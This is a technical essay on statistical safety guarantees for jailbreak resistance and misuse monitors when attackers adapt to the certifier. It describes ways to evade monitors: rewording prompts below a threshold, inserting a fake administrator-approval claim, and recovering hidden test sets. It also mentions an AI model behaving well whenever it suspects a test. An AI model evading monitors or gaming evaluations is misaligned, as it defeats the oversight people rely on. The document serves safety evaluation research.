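# Statistical safety guarantees against attackers who adapt to the certifier

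## What a jailbreak-resistance claim says and what the attacker may know

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to give help its safeguards should refuse, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play. Others spread it over many turns, put it into a cipher, or append a string of characters that a search program found. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that developers use to stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Examples include training the model to refuse and adding a monitor, a component that scores or blocks inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. Large developers combine several safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026,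 lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

The certifier tests the system and issues a claim about how often it fails. The certifier may be the developer or an outside auditor, and often uses a red team, testers who attack the system on its behalf. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, red teaming differs from benchmark testing in that testers interact with the model live and focus on whether its safeguards hold up under attack. The attacker is an opponent who tries to make the system fail, whether during testing or in use, and may be a person, a program or, in some analyses, the AI model itself.

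Claims of jailbreak resistance now often include a number, and sometimes a theorem. But an attacker can read the claim and the test behind it, and choose inputs accordingly. Whether the number still holds against such an attacker depends on exactly what the certifier promised.

### The four parts of a guarantee

In November 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% "chance of a break within one attempt" on requests for help with chemical weapons. To turn a figure like that into a guarantee, the certifier has to specify the bad event, the attackers covered, the source of the randomness, and the period covered.

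A bound on failures applies only to what a particular judge counts as a failure. In image classification, where much of this research began, a failure was a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that harm in free-form text is a matter of judgement, and that researchers usually have another language model judge it. Many such judges count every non-refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence could also run the same judge internally and block whatever it flags, which would give it a perfect score by construction.

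Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone who proposes a defence to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, researchers could limit capabilities by assuming that the attacker changes no pixel by more than a set amount. Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost never limit attacks on language models in this way, since any text might cause a violation. The certifier has to set a different limit, perhaps on the number of attempts or the money spent. The research organisation FAR.AI chose money in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which examines how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably.

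The probability in a jailbreak-resistance claim could be over the certifier's draw of prompts, the model's own sampling of words, or random choices made by the defender. Systems with the same average failure rate can therefore carry different risks. Suppose two systems both fail 1.4% of the time. In the first, every attack prompt works on 1.4% of tries, independently, so an attacker with fifty tries gets through about half the time, since 1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 0.51. In the second, 1.4% of attack prompts work every time and the rest never do, so repeating a failed prompt is useless, but an attacker who finds or buys a working prompt can get in at any time.

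A jailbreak-resistance claim may cover one attempt, a month of use, or the life of a model. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report separately on each major deployment, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also recommends that they report how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update closed models without announcing it. A certificate may therefore describe a system that is no longer in use.

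### Averages over prompts and bounds for every attacker

Most guarantees take one of two forms. A stochastic guarantee assumes that inputs come from a stated probability distribution *P*:

> For prompts drawn from *P*, the failure probability is at most *p*:
> $$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{failure on } x]\le p.$$

A game-theoretic guarantee replaces the distribution with a class of opponents *A*:

> For every attacker in class *A*, expected failures are at most *b*:
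> $$\mathbb{E}[N_T(a)]\le b\quad\text{for every } a\in A,$$

where $N_T(a)$ is the number of failures over *T* uses against attacker *a*. In the second form the expectation runs over the model's sampling, the defender's coins and any coins of the attacker's own. Nobody assumes anything about how the attacker picks prompts, beyond membership of *A*. Regret bounds, which limit how much worse the defender does than the best fixed choice on the same inputs, belong to this family, as do results on calibrated forecasts, where events given probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time.

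Both forms mix an average with a "for every", and the result depends on which comes first. Suppose a system faces 1,000 harmful requests, each with 100 possible wordings, and exactly one wording of each request gets through. A certifier who draws both the request and the wording at random finds a failure rate of 1%. A certifier who draws the request at random and then takes the worst wording finds 100%. Carlini and colleagues write this second quantity, for a model *f* with loss *L*, as

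$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

An input *x* and its correct answer *y* are drawn at random, and the attacker then replaces *x* with the most damaging *x′* within distance ε. The quantity to estimate is the average of this maximum damage over inputs. Without the maximum, it would be an ordinary test score, which a few hundred or a few thousand samples estimate well. Sampling inputs is not enough here because someone must also find the worst wording for each one, and random testing is poor at that. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure.

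The order can also go wrong in a second way. Suppose a developer can run only one of two filters on each prompt. One catches requests hidden in code, and the other catches requests hidden in role-play. For every attack there is a filter that stops it, but no single filter stops every attack. "For every attacker there is a defence" describes a defender who chooses after seeing the attack, but developers usually have to choose a safeguard before then. Users of the system need one defence that holds for every attacker in the class.

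UK AISI's alignment team points out in its 2025 research agenda that learning theory usually gives a success rate of 1 − ε for some small ε, and treats the failures as scattered at random across the data. In the worst case for safety, the team writes, a sufficiently advanced AI model can control where the failures fall. The agenda is concerned with the AI system itself as the opponent, but the same arithmetic applies to an outside user. A monitor that errs on one request in 10,000 and sees a million requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, makes 100 errors a day. If the errors fall at random, one lands on a dangerous request about every ten days, but an opponent who can place them can make all 100 land on dangerous requests every day without changing the error rate.

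### What the attacker knows

How freely an attacker can choose where the errors fall depends on what they can see. For example, a monitor might give each prompt a suspicion score, add up the scores for each account, block any account whose total reaches ten, and send a random 5% of prompts to a human reviewer.

| Attacker | What this means for the example monitor |
|---|---|
| Fixed distribution | Prompts keep arriving in the same mix as before, whatever the monitor does |
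| Oblivious | Writes a script of 500 prompts in advance and runs it to the end |
| Sees past outcomes | Notes which prompts the system refused and rewords the next one |
| Knows the monitor's rule | Also knows how prompts earn points and that ten points means a block |
| Sees the current score | Also knows that the account stands at 9.2, and sends only prompts worth less than 0.8 |
| Sees the random draws | Also knows which prompts the reviewer will read, and puts the harmful request in another |

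The rows of the table do not quite form a ranking. The term "oblivious" comes from the theory of online algorithms, which are programs that must answer each request before seeing the next. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines an oblivious adversary as one that knows the algorithm but must fix the whole sequence of requests in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the answers to earlier ones. According to Albers, in *Online algorithms*, the adversary always knows the algorithm, and the crucial question is whether it also sees the outcomes of the algorithm's past random choices.

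In the two-filter example, the number of prompts that get through depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose the developer flips a coin once, installs the filter it selects, and keeps it. The attacker knows everything except how the coin fell, and has 100 prompts to send. An oblivious attacker expects 50 of them to get through. An attacker who sees past outcomes learns from the first reply which filter is running, and expects 99.5. If the developer flips a fresh coin for every prompt, past outcomes carry no information and the expected number is again 50. An attacker who sees each flip before writing the prompt gets all 100 through.

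Ben-David and colleagues report a less artificial gap in caching. A cache is a small, fast memory, and the program that runs it must decide what to remove when it fills up. If the cache holds *K* items, an adversary can make any deterministic program miss requested items *K* times as often as the best plan made in hindsight. A randomised program can reduce that ratio to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K* against an oblivious adversary, which for *K* = 100 is about 5.2 instead of 100. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that randomness doesn't help against the strongest adversary they consider, who sees past answers and chooses their own at the end with full hindsight. Some deterministic algorithm can match any ratio that a randomised one guarantees against this adversary. So if a safety proof relies on randomness, the reader needs to know exactly what the proof assumes the attacker can see.

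If the monitor is deterministic, some rows of the table become equivalent. An attacker who knows the scoring rule and remembers their own prompts can work out the current score without seeing it, so hiding the score doesn't help the defender unless it also depends on something private.

Security researchers instead distinguish black-box attackers, who see only inputs and outputs, from white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters. The black-box attacker in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, observes replies, including refusals, and revises the prompt, which is the third row of the table. An attacker who has the model's parameters may still not know the monitor in front of it. *AISA* (2026), a defence paper, lets the attacker optimise prompts with full access to open stand-in models, but assumes that this attacker does not know which defence protects the target. "Adaptive"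 also has a second meaning in this literature, which concerns knowledge of the rule. Carlini and colleagues call an adversary adaptive if it has tailored the attack to the particular defence. An attacker may know the rule and still send a fixed script, or may learn from refusals without knowing the rule.

### When the attacker adapts

The same attacker may know little at one time and a great deal at another, so it matters when the adapting happens.

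During testing, a red team that chooses each prompt based on the last result is not drawing independent samples, so a formula that assumes independence does not apply to its count of failures. An opponent inside or behind the system can also adapt, by behaving well whenever it suspects a test.

Certifiers commonly apply test results to later cases by assuming exchangeability, which means that test cases and later cases could swap places without changing their joint distribution. An attacker can deliberately break this assumption by waiting to act until the evidence is fixed and the certificate has been issued. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) studies an attacker who leaves the system's behaviour exactly as it would be without an attack until certification, and intervenes only afterwards. Singh compares this to the devices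 that let cars pass emissions tests and pollute on the road.

An attacker facing a live monitor responds to it while it runs. Singh also tests this case, using a controller with access to both the monitor's rule and its current statistic (fifth row of the table). The guarantee here has to come from how the monitor responds to each move, not from the certifier's sampling.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

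Security's customary answer to which row a certifier should assume dates from 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six design rules for military ciphers. One of them was that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its method, so that only the key has to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, where a defender should assume that the attacker knows the inner workings of the defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) repeats it for language models.

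The principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace the secret easily and that an attacker who queries the system be unable to extract it. Fresh randomness for each input is acceptable, provided the attacker knows the distribution. A random vector that the defender picks once and adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

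For a commercial service, a claim restricted to attackers who don't know the monitor's design can be useful, because a company can keep the design private for months and many attackers only copy prompts from the internet. But such a claim covers only current attackers, and it weakens as the design leaks or people learn it by probing. A bound that holds when the attacker knows the rule also holds when the attacker doesn't, but a bound proved only for an attacker who doesn't know the rule may not hold against one who does.

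A recent defence paper shows what an honest restricted claim looks like. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, insert punctuation at selected points of a prompt before the model reads it, which disrupts the exact wording that many jailbreaks depend on and leaves ordinary questions readable. An evolutionary search found the insertion rule. Across 33 models and 22 kinds of attack, the share of responses that a judge model scored 8 or more out of 10 for compliance fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. (With the line at anything above 2, the defended figure would be 49.9%, so the choice of bad event matters here as well.)

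Reš and colleagues distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the defence, one who knows that some such defence is running, and a "rule-aware" one who knows the exact rule and can optimise against it. Their experiments cover only the unaware attacker. They claim no robustness against the rule-aware attacker, and note that attacks of that kind have mostly had success rates above 95% against two other defences, one of which also alters the prompt.

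The insertion rule does badly on the two conditions for a permissible secret. The paper prints a diagram of it, and the code is public. A developer could evolve a private rule instead, but replacing the secret this way takes a lot of work. At the published settings (50 candidate rules, 230 training prompts, 105 generations), it requires about 1.2 million calls to the target model and as many to the judge. The new rule might not stay private for long either, since a user could ask the model to repeat the prompt and see where the rule had inserted punctuation.

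## Bounds from randomly sampled prompts

The cheapest way to get a stochastic guarantee is to draw prompts at random from a distribution *P*, run them through the system and count the failures. Suppose the system fails on a fraction *p* of prompts from *P*, and the certifier draws *n* prompts independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, the certifier can reject every value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left is

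$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean prompts the limit is 0.0998%, or about one in a thousand. The 95% refers to the procedure: a certifier who always works this way sets the limit too low at most one time in twenty.

The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who might assume that a complication they had not yet seen had zero risk. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests. If a system has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to 0.14%. A system with a true failure rate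 of one in 10,000 would pass a test of that size without a failure 81% of the time.

When the system fails on *k* of the prompts, certifiers use the Clopper–Pearson limit, the largest failure rate *p* that would give a 5% chance of *k* or fewer failures. For three failures in 3,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.26%.

### What counts as one trial

The formula needs independent draws, and test prompts are often variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so they add less evidence than their number suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. For 3,000 prompts built from 120 templates, with ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test is then worth about 880 independent prompts, and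 the limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. (Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic and recommends modelling the correlation directly.)

A related problem arises when testers sample several answers to each prompt. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. As Kaur points out, this figure supports a bound on the share of prompts that fail. Users receive individual answers, however, and Anthropic did not publish enough to calculate the failure rate per answer.

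Kaur counts an adaptive red team's whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply. If thirty separate campaigns all fail, the certifier can therefore conclude only that the next campaign of the same kind has at most a 9.5% chance of success. Certifiers who want to use the individual prompts need a different tool, such as an e-process, which is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however the testers choose the next prompt.

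### Many attempts

Suppose all the premises hold and the failure rate is exactly 0.1%. An attacker who draws fresh prompts from *P* succeeds at least once in *N* attempts with probability 1 − 0.999^*N*, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. The table shows what a clean test implies for an attacker with 1,000 attempts if the true rate is as high as the test allows.

| Clean test prompts | 95% limit on the failure rate | Chance that 1,000 attempts succeed at that limit |
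|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 99.7% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 76% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To keep this attacker's chance of success to 5%, the certifier needs about 58 clean test prompts for every attempt the attacker can make. An attacker can realistically make hundreds of attempts. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which teams tried to slip instructions past an email assistant's defences. The teams that succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model acting as judge.

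An attacker who can reuse a working prompt needs to find only one. The 0.1% then measures only how many attempts the search takes, about 1,000 on average.

The calculation is different for an attacker who wants one particular request answered, because some requests are much harder to get through than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the share of requests that an attacker breaks within 1,000 attempts, using only 100 attempts on each. The paper tests three automated attacks on two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with 159 harmful requests. The obvious method applies the retry formula to the success rate observed for each request. But a request that gets through once in 500 tries has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100. The obvious method would then estimate its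 success rate as zero, although 1,000 tries would have an 86% chance of breaking it.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that success rates vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If *S*(*N*) is the share of requests broken within *N* attempts, it follows that for large *n* and *N*

$$1-S(N)\approx\big(1-S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

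With α = 0.4, for example, if 30% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts, about 12% will still be unbroken after 1,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. Success rates for a single attempt can also be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalization worked less often on the first try than a trained attack called ADV-LLM, but it was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, it had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

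*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) deals with many different queries instead of repeated tries at one. It estimates how likely each query is to produce a bad behaviour, and tracks how the highest probabilities grow with sample size. The growth follows a power law, so 1,000 test queries can be used to forecast the worst cases among 100,000 in deployment. Both methods give a developer a much better picture of risk than a single average. But their forecasts are for a given source of attacks or queries, and fail if the attacker switches to a better one.

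*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested an attacking program that had ten turns and could learn from its failures. It did no better than ten independent repeats of its first turn, which suggests that the retry formula is adequate for weak automated attackers. But when the researchers used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, to rewrite the attacker's instructions, success on a single turn rose from 20% to 26%. Selection can have a larger effect. In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded, a rate of 3.4%. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 30% of the time. On a selected subset of the competition data, ten queries were enough to bring success close to 100% for most models.

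### When the attacker's prompts come from somewhere else

A certificate for *P* can still cover an attacker who draws from another distribution *Q*, if the two are close enough. Let *r*(*x*) be the probability that the system fails on prompt *x*, and suppose the attacker gives no prompt more than *G* times the weight it has under *P*. Then

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,r(x)\;\le\; G\sum_x P(x)\,r(x)\;=\;Gp.$$

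Suppose 5% of the certifier's prompts hide the request in code, and an attacker sends only prompts of this kind, in the same relative proportions as the certifier. Then *G* = 20, and a certified rate of 0.1% means the attacker's success rate is at most 2%. If the attacker makes *N* attempts and stays within the factor *G* on each, whatever the earlier replies were, the chance of at least one success is at most *NGp*. With the same certified rate, *G* = 5 and 100 attempts, this bound is 50%.

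Once *G* reaches 1/*p*, the limit is 100% and the certificate gives no information. No proof could improve on this, because if each prompt either always fails or never does, an attacker who draws only failing prompts, in proportion to their weight under *P*, has a *G* of 1/*p* and always succeeds. For *p* = 0.1%, 1/*p* is 1,000, which is easy to exceed. An attacker who settles on one prompt that had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the test has a *G* of a million. If the prompt could not have appeared at all, no finite *G* exists. Kaur makes the same point without the factor, noting that all the failures could lie in a region that the test almost never samples and the attacker almost always uses.

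A sampled bound is most useful for ordinary users, for whom *G* can be close to 1 if the certifier samples from real traffic. A service with ten million conversations a day and a certified rate of 0.1% would have at most 10,000 expected failures a day, even if the conversations are related to one another, because expected counts add up. The bound also covers accidental failures, such as a harmless chemistry question that draws a dangerous answer. It covers people who copy prompts from a known list if the certifier samples from the same list. When the mix of requests may change, the certifier can test each category separately. If 3,000 sampled prompts in each of 20 categories produce no failures, the bound is about 0.2% for any mix of those categories, after allowing for 20 chances to be wrong.

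A standard benchmark is a poor substitute for real traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from real chats. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic for comparison.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, sampled from a richer distribution. Their method, C3LLM, certifies whole conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, they had language models write related but less openly harmful questions, and kept 100. They linked questions of similar meaning in a graph and defined several methods for randomly sampling a sequence of questions from it. One picks questions at random and sometimes puts a jailbreak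 text in front. Another, "adaptive with rejection", tends to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal. For each goal and sampling method, they ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval.

For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with random questions and jailbreak texts, the median interval across goals ran from 72% to 94%. For Amazon's Nova Premier it ran from 0 to 7.1%, the two-sided interval for 50 conversations without a failure. For Claude Sonnet 4 the interval depended heavily on the sampling method. It ran from 2.8% to 20.5% with random questions and jailbreak texts, and from 19.5% to 46.7% with the adaptive rule. An auditor who had certified the model using only random questions and jailbreak texts would have badly underestimated its failure rate under the adaptive rule. A person trying to break the model could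 do better than the adaptive rule, which is a fixed procedure with set probabilities.

The lower ends of these intervals are much more reliable against a capable attacker than the upper ends. If random conversations succeed at least 72% of the time, any attacker who can copy the sampling procedure can do as well, and a more skilled attacker will do better. Sampling can therefore show that a system is vulnerable to capable attackers, but not that it resists them.

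### Calibrating a monitor's threshold

A certifier can also use random samples to set up a monitor. Suppose the monitor gives each prompt a suspicion score and blocks those at or above a threshold, and the developer wants it to miss at most 1% of harmful prompts. Split conformal calibration chooses the threshold using harmful examples that were not used to train the monitor (hence "split"). With 999 such examples, the developer sorts their scores and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next harmful prompt is exchangeable with the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the prompt only if its score is among the lowest ten, which happens with probability 1%.

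For *n* harmful examples and a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is δ(*n* + 1) rounded down. If *k* is zero, the monitor has to block everything, so a 1% target requires at least 99 examples. The monitor meets the target no matter how good or bad it is, but a bad one blocks many harmless prompts.

The 1% is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over later prompts. With 999 examples, about 7% of developers who follow the recipe will get a true miss rate above 1.5%.

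Statisticians developed the method for prediction sets, such as a list of possible diagnoses. It guarantees coverage, which is how often the set contains the true answer. The method assumes exchangeability, which is slightly weaker than independence, but an attacker can break it just as easily. One who can reword a prompt until its score falls below the threshold gets past the monitor every time, whatever the monitor's calibrated miss rate.

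One response is to calibrate on examples that the developer has already attacked. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study this for classifiers whose inputs an attacker can change slightly. If the attack during calibration is as strong as the later one, the calibration examples and later cases are exchangeable again. If the strengths differ somewhat, coverage can stay near its target, for instance between 87% and 93% when the target is 90%. A stronger attack during calibration shifts the range of later attacks for which this holds but doesn't widen it, so the developer still has to guess how strong the attacker will be. Other conformal methods avoid the guess by updating the threshold as outcomes come in.

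Many monitors are general-purpose language models instructed to answer "block" or "allow", so they have no score to put a threshold on. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes two procedures that use statistical tests to choose the instructions. The simpler one, CPS, writes 20 candidate instructions using training data, then runs each on separate labelled examples and computes a Clopper–Pearson limit on its missed attacks. Because 20 candidates give 20 chances of a lucky result, each limit has to hold with 99.5% confidence for all of them to hold together with 90%. Among the candidates whose limit is below the target, CPS picks the one that lets the most harmless inputs through. The second procedure, CRISP, rewrites the instructions in response to test results, and accesses the certification examples only through a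 restricted interface that keeps the statistics valid.

The guarantee held in tests on BIPIA, a set of texts with hidden malicious instructions. Jawad and colleagues redrew the data 50 times with a target of at most 20% missed attacks. CRISP certified a set of monitor instructions in 49 of the 50 draws, and all 49 met the target on fresh test data. Tighter targets reduced usability because the monitor blocked more harmless texts. GPT-4o-mini let through 86% of them with the instructions CRISP chose for a 30% target, but only 58% with those for a 10% target.

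These are high miss rates for a system under attack. If a monitor misses 10% of attacks independently, at least one of ten attempts gets through 65% of the time. Jawad and colleagues state that the certificate does not cover adaptive attackers or a change in the mix of attacks. In a separate check of repeated attacks, they gave an attacker up to 100 variants of each of 30 malicious texts. The CRISP instructions with the 10% target let through at least one variant for no more than 7% of the texts, while instructions from an ordinary prompt optimiser reached 80% within 40 variants. This is encouraging, but 7% of 30 is two texts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The researchers also used the same variants against every monitor, so no attacker adapted them to the monitor being tested.

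### An attacker with a limited budget for changes

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves what happens to a calibrated threshold when an attacker can make limited changes to the monitor's input. The monitor scores each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending an email, moving money or editing a file, before it takes effect. Suppose the agent takes *H* actions in an episode, and the developer wants at most a δ chance that any harmful action gets through. Without an attacker, it is enough to calibrate the miss rate per action to δ/*H*, because the chances of a miss at each step then add up to at most δ. For 20 actions and a 5% target, that is 0.25% per action.

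Ray's attacker knows the scoring rule and the threshold, and can change the monitor's input within a budget ρ, for example by inserting up to ρ tokens (short pieces of text) into the output of a tool that the agent has used. The attacker can adapt from step to step. The proposed action stays the same, and so does whether it is harmful. Let η̄(ρ) be the most that such changes can add to the miss rate at any threshold. For a monitor calibrated on unattacked examples, Ray proves that

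$$\Pr[\text{a harmful action gets through}]\;\le\;\min\{1,\ \delta+H\,\bar\eta(\rho)\}.$$

Ordinary calibration therefore does not carry over to the attacked system. In the example above, the limit rises from 5% to 7% if the attacker can add 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, and to 100% if the attacker can add 5 points.

A developer who has verified an upper limit on η̄(ρ) that is smaller than δ/*H* can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to δ/*H* − η̄(ρ) instead. Here that means 0.15% per action, which raises the minimum number of harmful calibration examples from 399 to 666. The stricter threshold also blocks more harmless actions, and how many more depends on how well the monitor separates them from harmful ones. The restored guarantee holds for every attacker within the budget, but only if the harmful actions resemble the calibration examples, so it doesn't cover an attacker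 who thinks of a new kind of harmful action.

In Ray's experiments, strict monitoring interfered heavily with harmless work, even without an attacker. Ray tested 23 monitors on 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions, treating each as a single action. With a 5% target, every monitor had to block every instruction. Half of the 35 harmful instructions went to calibration, and a 5% target requires at least 19, so the sample was too small for any other result. With a 10% target, a monitor based on the Gemma-2-9B model missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones. In live runs of an agent, a strict monitor cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

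Ray then added a fixed 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action to what the monitors saw. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 monitors tested. Taken at face value, those results put η̄ at 0.2 or more for any attacker with a budget of 16 tokens, so these monitors can't meet a 10% target with the correction, even over a single action. The correction requires an upper limit on how much an attacker can raise the miss rate, but Ray's experiments give only lower limits, because an attacker who searched for the best text could raise it further.

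## Testing when the red team chooses each case from past results

A red team follows up on whatever nearly worked and stops when it has found enough or run out of time. Both habits invalidate the bounds that certifiers calculate for independent random draws.

Choosing when to stop based on past results can undermine a guarantee even if every draw is random. If the number of prompts is fixed in advance at 299, a clean run is fair evidence of a failure rate below 1%. But suppose the true rate is exactly 1%, and the certifier keeps drawing until 299 prompts in a row come back clean. Such a run will eventually occur, after about 1,900 prompts on average. Keeping the earlier failures in the record doesn't solve the problem. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who recomputes an ordinary p-value after every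 case, and stops once it looks significant, will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one.

Choosing each case from past results causes a different problem, because the observed failure rate no longer estimates any fixed rate. Suppose role-play prompts make up 10% of traffic and fail 5% of the time, while other prompts never fail, so the overall failure rate is 0.5%. A red team that concentrates on role-play after finding its first failure will record a rate near 5%. A team that starts with ten role-play prompts, and switches to other prompts if the system refuses them all, has a 60% chance of recording no failures.

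### Reusing one hidden test set

The developer can adapt too. A certifier often keeps a hidden test set, or holdout set, and scores each new version of the system on it. The developer sees each score, which reveals a little about the hidden cases, then changes the system and submits it again.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly this adds up. Its experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip, so no classifier can be expected to be right more than half the time on new cases. A simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard error in each. About 500 attributes pass that check by luck alone. A classifier that took a vote across 500 selected attributes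 scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst was following a common recipe for building classifiers and was not trying to cheat.

Theorems also limit how many questions a certifier can safely answer when the analyst does intend to cheat. The questions are statistical queries, which ask what share of a distribution has some yes-or-no property, such as the share of harmful prompts that a given filter misses. The certifier has *n* samples and must answer each query to within a small error. Plain sample averages are accurate for a number of queries almost exponential in *n* if the analyst fixes the queries in advance, but the number falls sharply if each query can depend on earlier answers. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer *n*^(3+o(1)) such adaptive queries, slightly more than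 *n*³. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) lowers this limit to the order of *n*², which nearly matches the best efficient method known. With 1,000 hidden prompts, ignoring constants, the limit drops from a billion queries to a million. Both results assume, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert).

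The proofs construct an analyst who recovers the hidden samples from the answers. Hardt and Ullman's analyst sends a batch of roughly *n*² queries built from a fingerprinting code, a tool for tracing pirated films to the customer who leaked them. If the answers are accurate, they reveal one hidden sample. Encryption stops the certifier from learning anything about a query except its value on the samples it holds. The analyst leaves the recovered sample out of the next batch and repeats the process until almost none remain hidden. The analyst can then easily write a query for which the samples give the wrong answer. A developer could do this by submitting a filter that blocks only the hidden prompts, which would get a perfect score. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that recovers the whole set with about *n*² queries in total.

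One objection to these proofs is that the analyst already knows the distribution and so has little reason to ask about it. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (Nissim and Stemmer, 2023) removes this advantage by having one party choose the distribution and another, who knows nothing about it, choose the queries. The hardness result still holds, but it requires the stronger assumption that public-key cryptography is possible.

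Certifiers can answer many more queries if they reveal less. Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which compares each query's answer on the training set with its answer on the holdout set. If the two are close (within 0.04 plus random noise in their experiment), the program returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of queries can then be exponential in *n*, as long as the number that reduce the budget stays below about *n*². In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

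Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, go further and release only "pass" or "fail". Suppose the hidden set has 1,000 harmful prompts, and a filter passes if it misses at most 2% of them. A filter whose true miss rate is 5% or more would pass with probability at most about 0.0005%. As long as every reply is "fail", the developer submits the same filters as if they had assumed from the start that each one would fail, so the sequence can be treated as fixed in advance. The chance that any of 1,000 such filters passes is therefore at most about 0.5%.

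The developer has to stop after the first pass, or after very few. If testing continues after one pass, that pass could have come in any round, so about 500,000 different submissions are possible over 1,000 rounds. The same calculation gives a limit above 100%. Doubling the hidden set to 2,000 prompts lowers the limit to about 0.001%. Protecting a test set against a developer who tunes to it therefore takes fairly few extra prompts. The score still applies only to prompts from the distribution that the certifier sampled.

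### Sampling traffic that an attacker steers

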